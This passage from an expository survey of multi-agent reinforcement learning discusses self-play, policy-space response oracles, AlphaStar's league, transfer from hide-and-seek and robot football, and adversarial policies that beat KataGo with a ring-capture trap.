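Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) generalized this idea into an algorithm called policy-space response oracles in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good reply to a given set of opponents. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Give each player a store containing one policy that moves at random.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
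3. Use the table to decide how often each stored policy should appear as an opponent.
4. Freeze the stored policies, draw opponents in those proportions, and train a new policy against them by reinforcement learning.
5. Add the new policy to the store and return to step 2.

Step 3 determines how the algorithm behaves. Putting all the weight on the latest policy produces the endless cycle in rock-paper-scissors, and equal weights produce fictitious play. A third option is to weight the stored policies by their proportions in a Nash equilibrium among them. If the store starts with only rock, the first reply is paper. With rock and paper in the store, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three in the store, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply can then do better than break even, so the algorithm stops. A large game could take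 far longer, because in the worst case the store has to contain every possible strategy.

Only the new policy learns during step 4, so each round is single-agent training. The rivalry comes from adding new policies to the store to counter the earlier ones. This method prevents cycles by keeping a varied set of past opponents, and it doesn't need a rival that adapts while the new policy trains.

The algorithm also reduced agents' tendency to adapt to one particular training partner. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in small mazes, repeated the training several times with the same method, and then paired agents from different runs. On one map, agents that had trained together scored 30.4 points between them, while agents from different runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On another map, where the agents could see less of what was going on, the loss was 72%. With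 a faster, parallel version of response oracles, the losses fell to 5.5% and 15%. This made the agents more general, but only across opponents in the same game.

A player that is general across opponents may be hard for any of them to exploit, or it may adapt to profit from each one's mistakes. In a simplified form of poker, a version of fictitious play eventually became harder to exploit, while response oracles won more against a fixed set of weaker programs.

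Balduzzi and colleagues added a variant meant to increase diversity. It trains each policy in the equilibrium only against opponents that it already beats or ties with, which builds on its strengths without fixing its weaknesses. The resulting populations outperformed those from the other methods in Blotto, but the researchers warn that the variant can produce many highly specialised agents, each with a trick that works on one opponent. The population then covers the game well even though its members are narrow, much as Sutskever expected of competitors that look for separate niches.

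Recent work has extended this framework more than it has changed the theory. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, uses a large language model to generate the new policies.

### How AlphaStar's league dealt with cycles

StarCraft II has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, and players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. The AlphaStar league stored almost 900 frozen players over 44 days of training. Its main agents played 35% of their games against the current main agents, and 15% against past main exploiters and old opponents they could no longer beat. The other 50% were against all stored players, weighted towards those that beat the main agents most often. This weighting matters because an average over all opponents can hide a rare strategy that wins every time.

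A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached its time limit, and then returned to its starting point. If it was winning less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it could practise against their older versions. A league exploiter joined once it beat every stored player in more than 70% of games or reached its own time limit, and then had a 25% chance of returning to its starting point.

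Vinyals and colleagues compared several designs in a smaller setting with one map and one of the game's three races. They measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They also recorded each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
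|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted towards the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong on the Elo scale as the mixed method did, but that agent forgot more. On average over the run, at least one of its past versions would beat it more than half the time. Training against past versions prevented this but was slow, because the agent spent many games on opponents it could already beat. Mixing the two methods kept most of the benefit of each.

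Adding exploiters helped more. The last column compares whole leagues, each using its best mixture of members, so a low figure means the league is easy to exploit.

| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against main agents trained without exploiters. Exploiters are extra learners, so some of that gain may come from the added computation. Human data made an even larger difference. The rating was only 149 without it, compared with 936 for an agent that only imitated people and 1,540 for main agents that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation gave the league a varied set of sensible strategies to begin with, so in terms of the spinning top, the agents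 started above the widest part.

The full league seems to have made steady progress. The equilibrium among all its players consisted mostly of recent players, which suggests little cycling, and the main exploiters did worse as training went on. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players, compared with 84% for agents trained by imitation alone. But they played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study them for weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiters had also missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later trained exploiters to pursue specific goals, and these were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses.

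### Why plain self-play worked in Go

AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, needed no league and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play. For each position, its neural network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. It plays the game out in this way and records the winner, z, as +1 or −1. The training then adjusts the network to reduce

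(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The improved network then makes the next search better.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues reported that it learned smoothly, without the oscillation and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. AlphaZero then learned chess and shogi with nearly the same method, even without one of AlphaGo Zero's safeguards. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over only after it won 55% of its games against the current best.

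The progress was smooth partly because players in Go, chess and shogi take turns and see the whole board, so every position has a best move that doesn't depend on guessing the opponent's plan. Rock-paper-scissors has no such move because both players choose at the same time. Cycles are more common in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft.

The search probably helped as well. While it looks ahead, the program chooses moves for both sides and tries to find the opponent's strongest replies. A trick that works only because of a weakness in the latest version will often fail during the search, so the network doesn't learn to rely on it. Search also makes the program much stronger during play. A larger network that trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that programs with search begin near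 the top of the game's skill range, where there are few styles to cycle through. These explanations fit the results, but testing them would require repeating the training without search. The smooth progress in Go is also weak evidence about many other tasks, because they have hidden information or lack an exact simulator in which to search.

Elo ratings can also make progress look smoother than it is. A rating gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *JiangJun* shows such a cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program for xiangqi, and other research found that superhuman Go programs could lose to much weaker opponents.

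### When one rival gets too far ahead

Learning against rivals can also stall without any cycle, because players learn little from lopsided games. In the Elo model, a small improvement in skill changes a player's chance of winning, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The change is about 25 times smaller when one side wins 99% of the time than in an even match. AlphaStar used the same expression to weight the choice of opponents for agents that were struggling.

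Bansal and colleagues saw this happen when they trained two simulated bodies to race past each other to opposite goals. When each trained only against the other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against older versions solved this, but very old ones could be too weak to learn from. They also trained humanoid wrestlers using several ways of choosing opponents, then had the resulting agents fight each other. On average, agents trained against the latest version won 25% of their bouts, those trained against versions from the whole history won 35%, and those trained against versions from the more recent half won 63%. An untrained humanoid falls over by itself, so an agent learns little from beating it. For a four-legged body, which stays up even when it moves at random, drawing opponents from the whole history worked best.

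When a learner plays against a copy of itself, neither side can get far ahead. One side is more likely to get too far ahead when they have different jobs, such as striker and goalkeeper, because one job may be easier to learn.

Evolutionary experiments with predators and prey have this asymmetry, and they give another reason to doubt that competition produces broad abilities. In a 1998 study, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved robot predators and prey against each other. They found that in some conditions, simple strategies that suited the current opponent and were easy to change when the opponent changed did better than complex strategies that worked against many opponents. An arms race of this kind can go on indefinitely, selecting for quick changes of tactics, without either side becoming more general.

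## Do skills learned by competing carry over to other tasks?

Agents that learn by competing sometimes do better on a new task than agents trained in other ways, but the advantage has mostly been small, and where it was large the comparison was uneven. The most direct tests date from 2017 to 2019 and used simulated bodies. Since then, researchers have put competitively trained policies into real robots and drones, but have mainly tested these policies on the task they were trained for.

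### Wrestlers in the wind

In an early test, Bansal and colleagues gave one of their humanoid wrestlers a new task, which was to stay on its feet in gusts of simulated wind. They removed its opponent and set the inputs that normally described the opponent to zero. Gusts came every 50 time steps, starting at step 50, and each weakened by a tenth at every step. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps. For comparison, they ran the same test on a humanoid that had the same type of network but had learned to walk without an opponent.

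| Strength of gust | Wrestler: average steps before falling | Walker: average steps before falling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler had never encountered wind, so its skill did transfer, and in the lightest gusts it stayed up about twice as long as the walker. But an opponent had shoved the wrestler throughout its training, while nothing had ever pushed the walker. The walker was also moving when the wind hit it. A fairer comparison would use a humanoid that learned alone to stay upright while a program pushed it at random. If that humanoid did as well as the wrestler, then the opponent would have improved the wrestler's balance only by pushing it.

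The wrestlers' skills didn't always carry over even to other wrestlers. After very long training, policies became good at beating their own opponents but did poorly against opponents from a separate run of the same training. To fix this, Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together and drew each opponent from the current and past versions of all three. With humanoid bodies, the best policy from such a group clearly beat the best of three that had trained separately. With four-legged bodies, the two were about equal, perhaps because four-legged wrestlers fight similarly in every run.

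A similar problem arose in a penalty-kick game, but it didn't involve an opponent. When the ball always started in the same place, the kicker learned to kick it only from there. When the starting positions varied widely from the beginning of training, it didn't learn to kick at all. It learned a more general kick when the researchers increased the variation gradually, which doesn't require an opponent.

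### Six phases of hide-and-seek

OpenAI soon tested for the transfer Sutskever had hoped for from self-play to other tasks. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek and then gave them five other tasks.

Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of it. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but they weren't directly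 rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

The play went through six phases.

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved a ramp up to the shelter and jumped in.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
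5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while holding the box beneath them.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth phase to be the last, and they doubt that this version of the game has a seventh phase. This sequence of phases is probably the clearest example of an autocurriculum.

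But the number of phases also depended on the environment. With random walls, even one hider and one seeker reached all six. Without walls, varied teams reached only four, and one hider against one seeker reached two, with the hider using boxes as movable shields. Players learned against each other in every version, so competition alone wasn't enough to produce all six phases. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a game world for large populations of agents, makes the same point, calling competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself".

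### The five transfer tests

In the transfer tests, each agent worked alone, with the same body and the same kinds of objects as in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues reset the last layer of the trained network and continued training the network on the new task. In the counting test, they froze the rest of the network and trained only a new output.

They compared these agents with one that started from a random network and one that had first trained by curiosity. The curiosity reward was 0.1/√N for reaching a situation for the Nth time, so it fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

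| Test | Task | Result for agents trained at hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
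| Object Counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls to the left or right, and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agent |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final score as the agent that started from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly |

The competitors won three of the five tests. Baker and colleagues presented the results as learning curves and described the differences as "not drastic". Most of the curves average only three training runs.

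Most surprisingly, an agent with no experience learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly faster than hiders that had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the trained agents had learned useful ways of representing their surroundings, which helped on three tests, but that their skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be reused.

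Even when earlier training helps, the benefit may not last. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) found that a small model first trained by self-play learned faster from three kinds of natural data than one that started from scratch, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

Baker and colleagues also gave the five tests to agents saved during each phase of hide-and-seek. Scores on Lock and Return rose with every phase, and agents from the sixth did 20% better than agents from the first. On Object Counting, agents from the first phase did much better than all the others, including the curious agent, but agents from later phases had lost the ability. The phase made little difference on the two building tests. Agents from the first phase, which hadn't yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as agents that had been through every phase.

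This is evidence that the arms race didn't teach a reusable building skill, because such a skill should have made agents from later phases better builders. The improvement on Lock and Return is more encouraging, but agents from the sixth phase had also played hundreds of millions more games, and may have improved because they had much more practice at finding their way around rooms.

### Relearning Dota 2

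OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, in April 2019. During training, it had to carry its skills across changes to that single game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes ten months of training in which the agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. During that time, the publisher updated the game, and OpenAI kept changing the network and the information it received.

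Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so the team developed a method it called surgery. The team altered the trained network to fit the new game or inputs, keeping its behaviour as close as possible to what it had been, and then resumed training. It did this more than twenty times, including once for a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the champions.

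The agent's skills were clearly useful after these changes, but keeping them limited its later improvement. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computation. The second agent won more than 98% of its games against the original. Some of that advantage came from settings the team had worked out while training the first agent. Even so, Berner and colleagues concluded that the original agent, with its long training history, had levelled off at a lower level of skill.

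This is also a narrow kind of transfer. Dota 2 has 117 characters, called heroes, each with its own abilities, and OpenAI Five could play only 17 of them. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. This suggests that one network can learn many heroes without much more training, but it doesn't show that an agent can play a hero it hasn't trained with. They also didn't compare their agents with one trained without rivals.

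### Robot football

A policy trained in a simulator has to work on a real robot, which never behaves exactly as the simulator predicts. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepMind's 51-centimetre-tall humanoid robots to play one-against-one football. On the real robot, the learned policy walked 181% faster than a hand-written controller and got up from the ground in 63% less time. These figures show the advantage of learned movements over hand-written ones, but not whether training against an opponent was necessary.

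Much of the learning happened before training included a capable opponent. Haarnoja and colleagues first trained one policy to get up and another to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost immediately. They then trained a single agent to imitate both policies and play against earlier versions of itself.

Without the two preparatory policies, competition didn't teach the agents to play football properly. Agents rewarded only for the score learned to roll over to the ball and knock it in with a leg. With extra rewards that discouraged lying on the ground, they learned to stand up and then stayed still. In this experiment, skills learned without a capable rival carried over into competition, the reverse of what Sutskever hoped for. *RoboStriker* (2026) similarly uses self-play to develop strategy for humanoid boxing and handles balance separately.

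Haarnoja and colleagues also tested whether agents learned better through self-play than against a fixed set of opponents. One group trained only against six varied players, while another trained against its own earlier versions. Both groups then played the six. The self-play agents did slightly better, although they had never trained against those players. This is good evidence that playing a series of improving opponents can prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones. But the six players didn't get harder as the learner improved, so the self-play agents could have done better because their opponents matched their skill. The test was also limited to football, so it doesn't show whether the skills carry over to other tasks.

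Bumping into opponents apparently wasn't enough to prepare the agents for real robots. In simulation, the researchers also pushed the robots at random every one to three seconds and varied things like friction, weight and sensor delays. Agents trained without these pushes and variations fell over every step or two on the real robots and couldn't score.

The robotics company Skild AI recently revived this approach on a larger scale. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the company's own account, describes how it started with S1, a general robot-control model trained largely on human data. The model played simulated football against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as its only objective. According to the company, it learned to dribble, shield the ball and tackle, and the policy then worked on a real humanoid robot.

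Skild AI calls this a "bright green flag" for self-play as a route to general intelligence in robots and says it is extending the method to everyday tasks. It has not yet published results on those tasks or a comparison with the same model practising alone. The announcement is therefore evidence that football skills can transfer from a simulator to a robot, but not that they help with other tasks.

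### Competition or practice?

These results could mean that competition teaches agents reusable skills, or that any agent would do just as well after practising as long with the same body and objects. Baker and colleagues trained four versions of a curious agent without a rival, and some learned to move boxes much more than others. On three of the five tests, the versions with better handling skills also adapted better to the new task, which lends some support to the importance of practice.

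To separate the two readings of the hide-and-seek results, researchers could train an agent alone with the same boxes and ramps for as many time steps as the competitors. A program would set it tasks such as closing off a doorway or getting over a wall, and make them harder as the agent improved. Both kinds of agent would then attempt the same new tasks. If the competitors still did better, practice alone couldn't explain the difference. The curious agents weren't an adequate control, because they were rewarded for novelty, which didn't require them to build anything. They also trained until their behaviour settled down, so they may have had less practice than the competitors.

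Nobody appears to have run this control. Two recent projects compared training with and without other learners more closely than the older work did, but neither tested the trained agents on a different kind of task.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the car manufacturer Xiaomi, compares two ways of training a self-driving policy with the same simulator and learning method. In one, the policy drove a single car among traffic that followed recordings or simple rules. In the other, called self-play, it also drove up to ten of the surrounding cars. The first scored 93.01 on average across six evaluations. The best self-play version scored 93.11, and three others scored between 92.2 and 92.4. These results give no sign that self-play made the policy a better driver in general. However, the engineers point out that traffic in the benchmark follows simple rules, so skill at dealing with more natural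 drivers earns no extra points. The results are also weak evidence about rivalry, because each car had its own destination and the game was not zero-sum.

Driving policies trained through self-play can also adapt too closely to each other. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), policies trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, did worse on two standard driving tests than Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Gigaflow handled unfamiliar conditions better, but *TerraZero* (2026) describes it as combining self-play with deliberately randomised conditions, so its better performance can't be attributed to self-play alone.

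The other project comes closest to providing the missing control. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones to race in a simulator and then flew them in a real arena. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 more for completing a lap first. They trained some drones in pairs and others alone with the same rewards, so the two methods differed "only in the number of agents".

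Training against a rival helped most on the hardest course. When the more complex of two tracks had obstacles, the drone trained alone completed none of its 50 three-lap runs, while the drone trained against a rival learned to fly around the obstacles. On the simpler track, the drone trained alone completed 98% of its runs with obstacles. When the two drones raced each other on that track without obstacles, the one trained against a rival won 62% of the races.

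This is stronger evidence that rivalry helps than the wrestlers provide, with two reservations. The researchers trained two drones in each competitive run and kept the better one, so that method had two chances to produce a good policy. A rival also changes what the rewards encourage, because a drone without one can't lose points by finishing second. The drones trained and raced on the same tracks, so the results show that competition can help an agent learn a task, but not that the skill transfers to another task.

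The drones did have to transfer from simulation to reality. When they did, the average speed of the drone trained by competing changed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for a drone trained alone. But the drone trained alone had a different reward, for progress towards the next gate, so either the reward or the competition could explain the difference.

Unfamiliar opponents were harder to deal with. In real races, the competitor met a drone trained with another method, which flew badly and lost to every other opponent. All three races ended in draws. The competitor crashed once at the start, when both drones rushed for the same gate, and twice when it had a clear lead.

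## Why can superhuman game players lose to weak opponents?

A general player should cope with opponents unlike the ones it trained against. The racing drones struggled with this, and so do much stronger systems. KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, is far better than any human. Yet researchers have trained an opponent that loses to beginners but beats KataGo in most games.

### Training an opponent against a frozen player

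To find such an opponent, a researcher freezes a trained policy, called the victim, and trains a second policy, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. Because the victim never changes, this is single-agent training, like practising against the tic-tac-toe script. The adversary only needs to find something this victim handles badly, so it doesn't have to become good at the game.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat simulated players that Bansal and colleagues had trained through self-play. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker trained through self-play won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground,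 and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues held constant the runner's inputs for the blocker's body position, so the runner could no longer see its opponent.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained through self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against a competent blocker but almost always beat the adversary. The adversary had been winning by showing the runner body positions that disrupted its policy. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

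The method didn't always work. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the bout, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also won much less often with four-legged bodies, perhaps because they have fewer joints it can use to confuse a victim.

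Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary lay in the runner's way and tripped it.

These victims were clumsy compared with people, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill.

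### Beating KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. Its developers measure how much it searches before each move in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the lines of play it has examined.

The adversary learned in a similar way, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner would lose every game against KataGo, so the adversary first played early versions of it. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more, so its opponents got harder as it improved, even though none of them was learning.

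The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It exploited a more serious weakness, which KataGo also had without the added rule.

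| KataGo's search before each move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search helps but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

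### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary uses this rule to set a trap.

1. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. It cuts off the ring's last means of escape and captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win the game.

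In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began its small group on move 20 and started to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

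KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. He gave an example in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two empty points that the opponent can't fill. A player can usually judge whether such a point is secure by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. This count can give the wrong answer when the group loops back on itself. Rings are rare in the training games, so training has put little pressure on the network to learn the exception.

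People can set the same trap. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He even won when the program started with nine extra stones on the board, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, a separate self-play program, and other players have since used the trap against several other programs.

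The adversary plays poorly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games against the public. Later adversaries were no better at ordinary Go. Gleave told Scientific American that "we've beaten them ourselves fairly easily".

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model predicts few such cycles among very strong players. If their account is right, KataGo is further from perfect play than its results against people suggest. Its Elo rating doesn't show this because it comes from games against other versions of KataGo, which are unlikely to use the adversary's strategy.

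### Three attempted repairs

Wu had known about the problem for some time. In a forum post under the username lightvector (*Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*), he dated its discovery to about 2020 or 2021. In December 2022, after the attack, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to defend against the original adversary.

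Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this repair and two others. For the second repair, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which works mainly by combining information from neighbouring points, and they suspected that this made it bad at judging large shapes.

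| Repair | KataGo's or the new program's search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the adversary from the last round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against an adversary trained separately | 512 visits | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

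The repairs made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, the 65% win rate in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But none of the repaired programs was as hard to trick as a person, and every adversary in the table used some version of the ring.

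Another adversary exploited a new weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then couldn't recapture, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

The nine rounds are the most informative of these tests because they were an arms race between two learning opponents. There was little sign of cycling, since each improved KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and most of the adversaries could beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Yet KataGo didn't learn to handle rings in general. The next adversary could win by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences, which don't make the trap any harder to avoid.

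Nine rounds may have been too few. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many the researchers could try. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

### KataGo since 2024

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he called the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the empty points they enclose and in the groups they are fighting, and there are too many combinations of these features for anyone to supply examples of them all.

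KataGo has also become stronger overall. Its training site announced new networks in March and April 2026, and the program has since adopted a transformer-based design. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports that the new design makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is encouraging, but the vision transformer also played at a top human level and still lost to the ring attack. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against newly trained adversaries.

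People still have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play without a handicap. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played it in 2026, the organisers gave him a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the match roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). He won two games to one, apparently without using the ring. Pelrine had needed no handicap, and could win even after giving KataGo nine stones, because he was playing against a specific weakness.

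### Is self-play to blame?

In self-play, a position enters the training data only if two copies of the program reach it in a game. Rings seldom come up, and the copies are poorly suited to correcting the resulting mistakes because they share the same weaknesses. A copy can exploit the errors it detects, but if both copies wrongly judge a ring to be safe, neither is likely to attack it. After the vision transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely cause, though they allowed that the fault could lie with deep learning in general.

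There is good evidence for the second possibility. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures without any opponent, are also sensitive to adversarial attacks. The most relevant evidence in Go comes from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), in which Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks for the full-sized board on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One of them, a standard convolutional network, also misjudged rings. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, its "attack probability", a measure of its vulnerability to the original adversary, was 70%.

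The other network alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers, which reduced the figure to 24%. This looks like a better fix than replacing the whole network with a transformer, but it was measured against an existing adversary, and a newly trained one might win more often. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer at 512 visits, but further training produced an adversary that won 78% even when the transformer searched much more deeply.

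This weakness can therefore arise without self-play. Human games probably contain few rings too, so a network trained either way has to extrapolate from more ordinary positions, which it does badly. People can usually learn the idea from a few examples, whereas KataGo trained on a great many and still failed on slight variations. The weakness seems to depend both on which positions are rare in the training games and on how well neural networks generalise to them.

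This is only a partial defence of self-play, because people expected more of it than of a fixed collection of games. They expected a rival to find the learner's weaknesses and force it to correct them. KataGo has played more than 95 million training games since late 2020, but playing against copies of itself never taught it to handle rings of stones correctly. It became extraordinarily good at the kind of Go its copies play but remained unreliable against a beginner who plays differently, even though beating that beginner requires generality only within a single game.

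Training against more varied opponents might work better. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods such as response oracles, which might discover the ring and train the weakness away. To test this, researchers could train three copies of the same network, one by plain self-play, one against a varied population and one on human games, then spend equal computation on attacking each. If the network trained against a population were much harder to beat, the lack of variety among KataGo's opponents would be a large part of the problem. If all three were about equally easy to beat, the fault would more likely lie in how neural networks learn.

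## Does broad ability come from rivals or from varied tasks?

KataGo trained for years against an equally strong opponent and stayed narrow, but it also trained on only one task. Other systems differed in how much they relied on rivals and on varied tasks, from agents that played one game on endless new maps to an agent that practised alone on millions of puzzles. Across these systems, breadth depended much more on how varied and well chosen the tasks were than on whether the agents had rivals.

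### Thirty agents and a new map every game

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained DeepMind agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players each guard a flag. A player scores by taking the opponents' flag and carrying it back to base while their own team's flag is still there. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

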